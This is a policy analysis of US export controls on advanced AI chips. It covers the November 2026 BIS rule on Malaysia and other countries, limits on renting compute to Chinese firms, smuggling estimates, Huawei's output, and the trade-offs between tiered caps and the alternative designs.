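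The headquarters rule had been part of the worldwide requirement since January 2025. In the preamble, BIS described the headquarters rule as a current requirement, so it evidently meant the rule to survive the repeal. It is less clear whether an Emirati company that is not on the July list still needs a license. In July 2026 BIS had moved the United Arab Emirates out of group D and relied on the worldwide requirement to keep the country's chip licenses in place, but BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the Emirates.

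### Licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any of the five countries, and owners there need one to transfer the chips to another company in the same country. BIS had not restricted ordinary buyers in these countries in 2023, but it now cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five.

The rule's coverage of Southeast Asia was unsurprising after the July 2025 draft. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because the smuggling reports behind the earlier drafts concerned Asia.

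The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS's summary does not include a test for removing countries.

Companies with their head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. According to Stan, the exemption depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says the duty to report falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which will often be the seller rather than the American buyer.

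This exemption is far more generous than the Diffusion Rule was for the same companies. Under that rule, an American cloud company with universal status could have placed up to 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia, after meeting the FedRAMP High security standard. Now it can install any number of chips there without a license, and BIS's summary mentions no security standard for the building.

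The summary exempts a buyer if it *or* its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The 2025 test for universal status also used "or", which caused problems. Read literally, the exemption would let a Singapore group buy through a subsidiary headquartered in Texas, unless BIS closed that route in the detailed conditions. A smuggler would also have a reason to work through an American company, and monthly reports would reveal the sale only after the chips had left.

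Compared with the text of the 2025 rule, small buyers lost the most. A Malaysian university could have received up to 1,700 H100s a year under LPP. Now it apparently needs a license for even a single eight-chip server, unless it has an American parent. But the change also closes the loophole for shell companies that Patel and colleagues had criticized.

Chip designers in the five countries also face a change. A separate rule from January 2025 requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip belongs in category 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless the foundry can rebut the presumption or BIS has approved or authorized the designer. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. A start-up in Singapore that designs a processor for cars may therefore find it harder to get a foundry in Taiwan to ship it.

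BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, three days before it took effect, whereas exporters had four months to prepare in 2025. A conditional 30-day clause protects some shipments already on their way.

### Why renting chips was outside the rules

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that move from one country or person to another. When a Chinese developer rents H100s in Malaysia, the chips don't move. BIS had therefore left rentals outside the EAR in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the agency took a similar view of software. A company that let foreigners use a program on its American server did not export the program, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

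This works well enough for an online accounting program, where the customer sees some figures and never possesses the software, but it works badly for AI training. A developer that rents a cluster for three months leaves with a trained model, which is what it would have wanted the chips for.

BIS had already restricted remote access for particular buyers. It put conditions on approved data centers in 2024 and 2025, and its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China required Chinese recipients to screen their customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. An ordinary Malaysian data center faced no such condition. In its May 2025 policy statement on AI training, BIS warned such data centers only about customers they knew to be working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

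In November 2026 BIS regulated the delivery of the chips according to what the data center would do with them, but still did not declare that renting is an export. A supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that will provide companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country with more than 12,000,000 TPP, directly or indirectly. BIS decides applications case by case.

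The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it apparently does not affect data centers in the United States. A Chinese company could still rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia. That is odd if the worry is what the company will train on them, though US officials can supervise a data center at home more easily than one in Johor, the Malaysian state with much of the country's data center capacity.

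The control covers data centers in any foreign country that serve customers headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mistakenly describes the data centers themselves as being in those countries.

### How much computing power is too much

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals the performance of about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. In eight-chip servers, 760 H100s would draw about one megawatt, a tiny part of the 3 gigawatts that Patel and colleagues found under construction in Malaysia.

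The threshold of 760 H100s is less than half the 1,700 a year that BIS in January 2025 considered far too few to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. But they could perform the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, and 1,700 could do so in less than two. The lower threshold therefore makes sense if officials now worry about efficient models as well as the largest ones.

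BIS also wanted to limit the running of finished models, which takes many chips if a model has many users. The control counts computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. If a Chinese developer serves its chatbot to Indonesian customers from a data center in Johor, that power is presumably still "for" the developer. On this reading, the rule limits the foreign business of Chinese AI companies as well as their training.

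It is less clear whose computing power an operator has to add up. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary and "an entity" in the background section. If a data center rents 500 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese retailers, the total of 1,500 chips is twice the limit, but no retailer exceeds it alone. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for companies of this kind, which suggests adding the retailers' chips together, and a careful operator would do so.

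Operators must also add up the TPP of their sites if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might have three sites near Johor Bahru, each renting 300 H100s to Chinese customers. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, so nobody needs a license if the sites are separate. If they are linked, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the next delivery of chips for that purpose needs a license.

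Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. A Chinese developer could also stay below the limit at each operator by spreading its rentals across unrelated ones. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. It could more easily split up the work of running many copies of a finished model. But if it sent each user's request to whichever site was free, it might itself have "linked" the sites by balancing workloads between them.

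BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could be large, as Chinese companies run some of the world's biggest shopping and video services. It will also be difficult to police, since an H100 that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the operator usually knows who its customer is but may not see what the customer runs.

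### Chips already in place

A rule that applied only to new deliveries would have left existing Chinese rentals alone. BIS dealt with this in two ways.

First, it treated a change in use as a transfer that needs a license. If a Malaysian data center bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later wants to rent them to a Chinese laboratory, it has to apply to BIS even though the chips stay in place. This holds even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A foreign manufacturer also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into its own servers. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS did not allow that exemption here.

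Second, BIS gave data centers that were already supplying more than the limit before the rule came out 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". If a license took 76 days, as the Semiconductor Industry Association had counted for allied countries in early 2025, an operator would have had to apply by about 3 December 2026 to meet the deadline.

The legal basis for the deadline looks weak. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and began renting them to a Chinese company in 2025 has not since exported anything or changed how the chips are used. BIS seems to recognize the problem, because it threatens to withhold future chips rather than punish past conduct. That threat is serious for an operator that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but less so for one that has finished building.

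The deadline is also hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2026 guidance, which let data centers keep using, "until further notice", chips that Chinese subsidiaries had bought without licenses. Many of these data centers presumably supply computing power to their Chinese parents, so the new control would cover them if they exceed 12 million TPP. They should probably treat the November rule as ending the permission given in May.

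### One Malaysian project under both rules

Suppose a company plans a data center in Johor with 10,000 GB300s, which total about 600 million TPP, or 37,900 H100-equivalents. It hopes to rent 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese retailer that wants to train an ordinary shopping model. The table compares the Diffusion Rule, as it would have operated, with the November 2026 rule.

| Situation | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
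|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company without approved status owns the chips | License, approval presumed; uses 76 percent of Malaysia's cap | License; no published cap |
| A second Malaysian company then orders 10,000 more | Denial expected beyond the first 3,200 or so | License; no published cap |
| An American cloud company owns the chips | No individual license with universal status, if the site stayed within 7 percent of its total | No license, but monthly reports |
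| A Japanese cloud company owns the chips | Same as the American company | License |
| The owner rents 2,000 chips to the Chinese retailer | No license, unless the owner knew of a forbidden use | License, decided case by case |

The Malaysian owner had a better option in 2025 than the first row suggests. With national status, it could have held the equivalent of 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026, outside Malaysia's cap, if it had met the security conditions. In 2026 it does not have to meet those published conditions, but it cannot look up how many chips it may have, and BIS can attach conditions to its license that its competitors never see.

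The American company is much better off in 2026. Under the 2025 rule, it would have needed about 540,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit, so only the largest companies could have qualified. A smaller cloud company with 50,000 chips can now build the whole project in Johor.

The Chinese customer is worse off. Its 2,000 GB300s are ten times the new limit, so it needs permission for a harmless project that would not have needed it under either the Diffusion Rule or the May 2025 statement. Under the November rule, a model's purpose matters only if the model is a recommender system or when officials review the application.

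### Malaysia, Congress and the lawyers

Malaysia had begun to respond before the rule came out. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was considering a law to let the government monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A day later, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in the country. The lenders acted on the prospect of controls, so the figure is evidence of how exposed the industry is but does not measure the effect of the rule itself.

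Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which also reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021. Once Washington officially communicated its requirements, Malaysia would notify the 117 data-center projects it had approved, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government asked about licensing and about providing data-center services to third parties. Those are sensible questions, since an operator who rents to a reseller may not know whether a Chinese company is the final customer. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that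 the government would review chip shipments for illegal reexports with help from customs, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

The governments had reason to cooperate. BIS wrote that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls among the possible consequences. A country could therefore lose trade for failing to police private companies.

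Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more guarded on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. Malaysia would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

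That is a different subject from the November rule, which concerns advanced AI chips entering Malaysia and computing power that data centers there rent out. Anwar may have been describing a separate point in the trade talks, since the condition was "subject to the existing agreements". BIS does not need Malaysia's consent to license American chips, but Malaysia can offer or withhold help with inspections, customs records and prosecutions.

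Anwar also said that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, and pointed to Google's $15 billion project there. American companies are exempt, so Google can bring in its chips without a license, and Malaysia may keep much of the investment while local owners wait for permission.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He added that the most advanced chips were not for sale to China. That is consistent with current policy only because "most advanced" excludes the H200, which BIS has been willing to license for China since January.

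Morrison Foerster expected some provisions to have major implications for a broad set of industries, and singled out the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. A data center with Chinese customers has to act on the current wording, because the rule is already in force and the data center's own deadline comes only four weeks after comments close.

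### A shorter list and an American exemption

The November rule sorts countries again. The Diffusion Rule restricted every country and then exempted 18 partners, whereas the new rule names the countries where ordinary buyers need a license and leaves most countries without that requirement. Poland, Switzerland and Portugal now have what they asked for in 2025, and they didn't have to negotiate for it. Malaysia and Singapore, which were in the same tier as Poland in 2025, are now in a more restricted group.

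The new list has a clearer purpose than the old one because diversion, one of BIS's two tests for the first tier in 2025, is now the only stated ground. But BIS again published no scores or explanations for individual countries, so Brazil in 2026 is in much the same position as Portugal was in 2025. The rule also has no caps, so it does not address BIS's earlier concern about very large clusters in countries with weak security.

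The rule also makes a company's nationality matter more. In 2025, a company from one of the 18 partners, such as Japan or Germany, could apply for the same universal status as an American one. In the five countries, such a company now needs a license, while its American competitor only needs to have its shipments reported. Allied governments are unlikely to object as loudly as the Commission and Poland did, because their own territory is unrestricted, but their cloud companies will compete in Southeast Asia on worse terms than American ones.

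## The arguments for and against sorting countries into tiers

The United States has sorted countries for AI chip exports twice in two years, and Poland and Malaysia came out differently each time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) framed the underlying question as how widely the country should share its AI technologies. The case for answering it with published tiers and caps depends on five claims:

1. Computing power largely decides which countries lead in AI, and officials can count it.
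2. Chinese developers get a serious amount of American computing power through third countries, by smuggling chips, renting them or training models there.
3. Buyers have no good alternative to American chips, so the United States can set terms.
4. Caps persuade buyers to accept better security and do not drive them to Chinese suppliers.
5. BIS can run the system.

The case for the tiers depends on all five claims. A critic can agree that computing power matters and that smuggling is common but still reject the tiers on the grounds that BIS could not administer them.

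### Whether computing power decides who leads

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, published an explanation of the Diffusion Rule the day after the White House announced it. Its opening, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads around the world. Egan (2025) explained in *Global Compute and National Security* that chips were chosen over other inputs because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, while know-how leaks easily. Egan also quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

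Researchers can estimate the total number of chips fairly well. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from its quarterly revenue, its comments on which products are selling, and reported prices. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to calculate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These methods give national totals but do not show who holds a particular chip, which an official enforcing a cap would need to know.

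The rule's measure of computing power is also open to question. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of an H200 but so much memory bandwidth (the speed at which it can read stored data) that it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Chinese buyers probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic power. The Diffusion Rule's caps measured arithmetic power and left out the H20 altogether, so they suited the training of large models much better than the everyday use of AI, which takes up a growing share of the world's chips.

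RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition with China as a marathon to spread AI rather than a sprint to be first to build one decisive system. Computing power still matters, because a service with millions of users needs a great many chips. But this supports controls on China better than caps on India. If the aim is for the world to use American AI, an Indian company that runs American models on American chips helps achieve it, and a cap gets in the way. AEI, a Washington think tank, makes that argument for spreading the technology as widely as possible.

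### Smuggling, rental and training abroad

Every estimate of chip smuggling extrapolates from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of China's computing power for training models that year.

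Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow of chips into China from the export end and from the Chinese end. For the first estimate, it adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduces the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it for undiscovered cases. For the second, it multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between 204 and 12,000), then adds an amount for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

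The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have licensed to one second-tier country.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
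| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk analyst | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates in the table are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's calculation for the Chinese end follows the CNAS method. Much of the uncertainty comes from guessing what share of diversion investigators detect. Epoch assumed 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

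Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' customs figures seldom match, and these cover more than AI servers, but bookkeeping differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

The documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only chips that trade records or government documents named explicitly.

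Two cases bear on whether tiers would have stopped the smuggling. Together they make up nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors alleged that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

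Purchases on that scale were too large for the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. If Megaspeed's whole stock had the same mix of models as its missing chips, it was equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, six times Malaysia's cap. Megaspeed would have had to apply for a license or for approved data-center status, and approval would have come with a chip count twice a year. The Megaspeed case is good evidence for requiring licenses and checking on chips after the sale. It is weaker evidence for caps, because a license requirement without a cap would also have brought Megaspeed to BIS's attention.

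Checks have to continue after the chips are installed. One broker on Epoch's list arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. The chips still went to China, according to the investigation Epoch cites.

Chinese companies may get as much computing power by renting as by smuggling. Harithas reported a forecast that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If all that capacity powered H100 servers, it could run close to 500,000 H100 chips. Epoch's smuggling estimates exclude rented chips.

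Some developers also travel abroad to use chips. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government began checking the report.

The Diffusion Rule would have affected rentals mostly by making chips scarcer. According to Harithas, it aimed to "depressurize the flow of compute globally" so that less surplus computing power could reach China. This approach is imprecise, because a cap on Malaysia leaves fewer chips for Malaysian hospitals as well as for ByteDance. BIS's November 2026 limit on rentals applies directly to Chinese customers, but its exemption for recommender systems could cover much of ByteDance's work.

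### How much Huawei can supply

In January 2025 the United States had almost no competition in selling AI chips abroad. Winter-Levy reported that Huawei did not appear to have built any data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Rhodium Group found that Huawei was building data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none of them had the hardware for AI. American officials reasoned that China would not export many chips while its own companies were short of them.

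In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it made about 800,000 and expected 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in computing power, though. The table gives Epoch's estimates for 2026, and its last two rows compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
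| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price per chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. But the Huawei and Nvidia chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters a good deal to a buyer that mainly wants to run existing models. Nvidia's software is more mature, so a buyer would probably get less out of the Huawei chip than these figures suggest.

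American leverage depends on how many chips a buyer wants. The first phase of the Stargate project in Abu Dhabi, with about 378,000 H100-equivalents, would take more than 40 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, so the Emirates have no realistic alternative to American chips on that scale. A government that wants 20,000 H100-equivalents for a national project could turn to Huawei, which could supply four such projects by exporting a tenth of its 2026 output. The Diffusion Rule set the same cap for both kinds of buyer, but its leverage was weakest over countries with modest plans, which posed the least risk.

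Huawei's output also depends on how well the United States and its partners enforce other controls. The main constraint on that output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch reports that much of Huawei's 2025 production used processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Egan, Huawei illegally obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC through a shell company. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

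McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that Huawei could not catch up and that the United States should keep its controls. Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Huawei has nevertheless begun selling abroad. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that overseas customers could rent clusters of Ascend 950 chips from 30 November 2026. Renting may let Huawei serve them without shipping any hardware. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei was also preparing to launch its chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei evidently expects to find customers there, even though South Korea was in the first tier and could have bought as many American chips as it liked.

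### What a cap adds to a security condition

The caps were meant to push ambitious second-tier companies toward the security conditions. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, these companies had to seek national status or work with an approved first-tier company.

Harithas described how this would have affected a Malaysian developer. The developer borrows heavily to build a site for the newest chips and needs customers quickly to repay the loans. If approval from four American departments takes months, the racks stay empty while interest and staff costs continue. Its easiest way out is to lease the building to an American cloud company that already has approval, which brings in rent but gives up the more profitable business. The chips then belong to a company Washington trusts, and customers get used to that company's software.

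G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips, which is the best evidence that pressure can improve security. It did so under a license requirement with no published cap. Officials don't need a national quota to refuse a license until the buyer meets a security standard. The quota would matter only if BIS felt bound to approve ordinary applications, as the presumption of approval in the 2023 rules implied.

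Critics such as Harithas predicted that countries would respond by building their own technology. Egan found signs of this by mid-2025. The Dutch parliament had approved motions for a national cloud, and the European Commission was seeking the equivalent of $230 billion for AI infrastructure. However, the caps cannot have been the main cause, because the Netherlands was in the first tier and European governments had other disputes with Washington that year.

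Later American decisions gave foreign governments more reason to worry. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare (2026) that on 12 June BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Such an order treats Britain and Yemen alike, so it may lead a government in any tier to want its own supplier.

The caps never took effect, so there is no direct evidence of how countries would have responded to them. The nearest comparison is between Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Ordinary Malaysian companies could buy American chips without a license until November 2026, yet Malaysia still considered Huawei for its national project. The Emirates needed licenses throughout and stayed with Nvidia. Two cases can't settle the question, particularly because the Emirates wanted far more chips than Huawei could provide, but they suggest that countries may consider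 Huawei even when American controls are loose and don't always turn to it when controls are tight.

The caps had one visible effect before the compliance date. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware linked the rise to buying ahead of the rule. Harithas estimated the value of Malaysia's entire three-year cap at about $1.25 billion. Not all of those computers held AI chips, but four months' notice of a quota gives buyers a reason to stock up before it takes effect.

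Unlike security conditions, caps also serve to keep most of the world's computing power in the United States and its closest partners. That works only if those countries can build data centers fast enough. Egan cites estimates that training a leading model may need 5 gigawatts by 2030, and notes that data centers in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Winter-Levy thought the Diffusion Rule made sense only alongside reform of American energy and building permits. Without such reform, a cap on Brazil might delay a data center there but not bring it to Texas.

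### Countries that had done nothing wrong

Most second-tier countries had no known record of passing chips to China. SemiAnalysis said the group ranged from Singapore, which the United States allows to buy F-35 fighter jets, to Yemen, which attacked American tankers.

Defenders replied that the caps would affect only a few countries with big data-center plans. Harithas answered that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". His point was partly practical, because people more readily accept a system run by someone else if they think they could rise in it.

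No country has a right to American chips, and Washington refuses to sell many kinds of weapons to friendly states without accusing them of anything. AI chips are harder to treat this way because hospitals, universities and banks use them. A country that cannot get enough of them may fall behind in ordinary services. Rhodium Group expected rationing to cause diplomatic trouble if countries came to see computing power as a universal right.

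The complaint is stronger against the caps than against the security conditions. A buyer can meet a requirement to guard its building and account for its chips, and that requirement obviously relates to the risk its cluster creates for others, but a buyer without approved status can do nothing about a quota that another buyer in its country has used up.

The costs and benefits also fell on different countries. Harithas found that nine of the 18 partners had more than a gigawatt of AI data-center capacity planned, compared with four countries in the whole second tier. He expected Australia to gain most, by taking projects that companies could no longer build in Southeast Asia. Some of the investment Malaysia lost because of a policy aimed at China would have gone to Australia, which had done nothing to earn it. Compensating Malaysia, for example by helping it meet the security standard, would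 have partly answered this objection.

### A fixed cap as AI gets cheaper

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to Egan. At that rate, it would fall roughly 22-fold over the three years that the Diffusion Rule's cap covered. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in January 2028.

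A buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in one year without a license. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would need more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, but about 75 days to perform 4.4 × 10^24. By the time the cap expired, a buyer using only the small-order exception could have trained a model that it could not have trained at the start.

But the largest developers keep adding computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a fixed cap shrinks about 16-fold relative to new supply over three years. By 2026, a second-tier country's three-year allowance equaled about 0.2 percent of what Nvidia was expected to ship that year.

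Whether caps become less effective over time depends on their purpose. A cap can delay a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, for a few years at most. But if the aim is to keep other countries well behind the frontier, a fixed cap becomes stricter every year even if no one changes it. BIS gave reasons of both kinds in 2025, and a single number could not suit both.

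In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to examine the first kind of danger. As an ability gets cheaper, more people find it worth acquiring, so the authorities have to watch more people. Even if policy doesn't change, the controls can fail because enforcement comes to cost more than a government will pay. Sytsma concludes that export controls provide extra time, which governments should use to build defenses against particular harms. For biological weapons, that might mean closer control of laboratory materials, which stay scarce after the models are common.

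Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should therefore concentrate on regulating it at home. Both sides expect the controls to fail eventually, but they disagree about how much the delay is worth. The value of a two-year delay depends largely on whether governments use it to prepare.

### Whether BIS could run the system

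Winter-Levy supported much of the Diffusion Rule's reasoning but warned that it would need "competent bureaucratic administration" to avoid long delays. Judging by departures up to April 2026, BIS has since shrunk from about 530 people to 430, who handle every kind of controlled export.

BIS's enforcement budget was $57 million in fiscal 2024. Egan compared that with three smuggled shipments of AI chips that journalists had uncovered, for which Chinese buyers paid $103 million, $120 million and $230 million. The gap looks larger for smuggling as a whole. In Epoch's account of the Supermicro case, about 141,000 H100-equivalents sold for $2.5 billion, or nearly $18,000 each. At that price, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate of total smuggling were worth almost $12 billion. Two years of BIS's enforcement budget is about 1 percent of that.

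Supporters of tiers can fairly answer that the Diffusion Rule reduced the need for staff through its exceptions, company-wide approvals and use of outside assessors. Few countries had big data-center plans, so BIS could also have concentrated its staff on perhaps half a dozen places.

Keeping a running total for well over a hundred countries and estimating the threshold for closed models would also have added work. The rule's drafting errors and the year of confusion over Chinese subsidiaries are reasons to doubt that the agency would have done this work well. A simpler rule would have failed less often with the same staff.

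Host governments can do some of the work. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia was planning tighter rules in response. C4ADS recommends cooperation between BIS and governments in the region, along with checks on buyers after the sale. But a government asked to police its neighbors' trade will want something in return, and a country that BIS has just put in a lower tier may be less willing to help.

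### Four designs compared

The United States has used a version of each main alternative to published tiers. The Gulf agreements are deals with single governments, and the November 2026 rule is a targeted list with an end-use control. The table's option of security conditions without caps would extend the 2024 program for approved data centers to any large cluster outside close allies.

| Test | Published tiers with caps | Security conditions without caps | Deals with single governments | Targeted list and end-use controls |
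|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching large-scale diversion | Good, if BIS tracks the totals | Good, if chip counts continue | Good where there is a deal | Good in listed countries; smugglers can move |
| Limiting rental to Chinese companies | Mostly indirect | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the terms | Direct, above a threshold |
| Securing the largest clusters | Strict, published standard | Strict, published standard | Terms confidential | No general standard |
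| Treatment of a country with no record of leaks | Capped, reasons unexplained | Its companies can qualify | Depends on what it can offer | Unrestricted unless listed |
| Effect of better chips | Fixed cap tightens every year | Little | Governments can renegotiate | Rental threshold goes out of date |
| Work for BIS | Heavy | Heavy | A few large negotiations | Moderate, but hard to verify abroad |

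A targeted list burdens honest buyers least, because most countries are not on it, but smuggling routes can shift to countries it leaves out. C4ADS found shipments through India, which is not among the five countries BIS added in November 2026. BIS can add India later, but only after officials notice the problem, and buyers there can stock up if they see the change coming. A worldwide license requirement avoids that delay by making buyers everywhere visible to BIS from the start.

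Bilateral deals suit the few countries that want very large clusters, but negotiating them with a hundred governments would be far too slow. Egan recommended such deals for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil, with terms tailored to each, and proposed building the most advanced clusters with Australia and the United Kingdom. In other countries, American companies would supply computing power below the frontier. Egan also wanted the deals to come with clear security standards, which would remove some of the secrecy that makes the Gulf agreements hard to judge.

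Security conditions without caps match the risks of theft and diversion most closely. They apply to the cluster, which is what an intelligence service or smuggler would target, and a careful company in Portugal can meet them. They are expensive to meet, so a single standard for every site would again favor the largest American cloud companies. BIS could scale the conditions to the number of chips, as its abandoned draft of March 2026 would have done, and require much less of a university with 2,000 chips than of an operator with 200,000.

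Security requirements would not prevent a wealthy state from building the world's largest cluster, provided it guarded the building well. Egan worried that countries with plentiful energy and few planning restrictions could overtake the United States this way. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to want some kind of ceiling, but it need not be a national quota. BIS could limit the size of single clusters outside close allies and raise the limit each year as the frontier advances.

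BIS can combine the control on renting to Chinese companies with any of these designs. It will need such a control however it treats Malaysia's own purchases, because a customer in Beijing can still train a model by renting computing power from a licensed, well-guarded data center in Johor.
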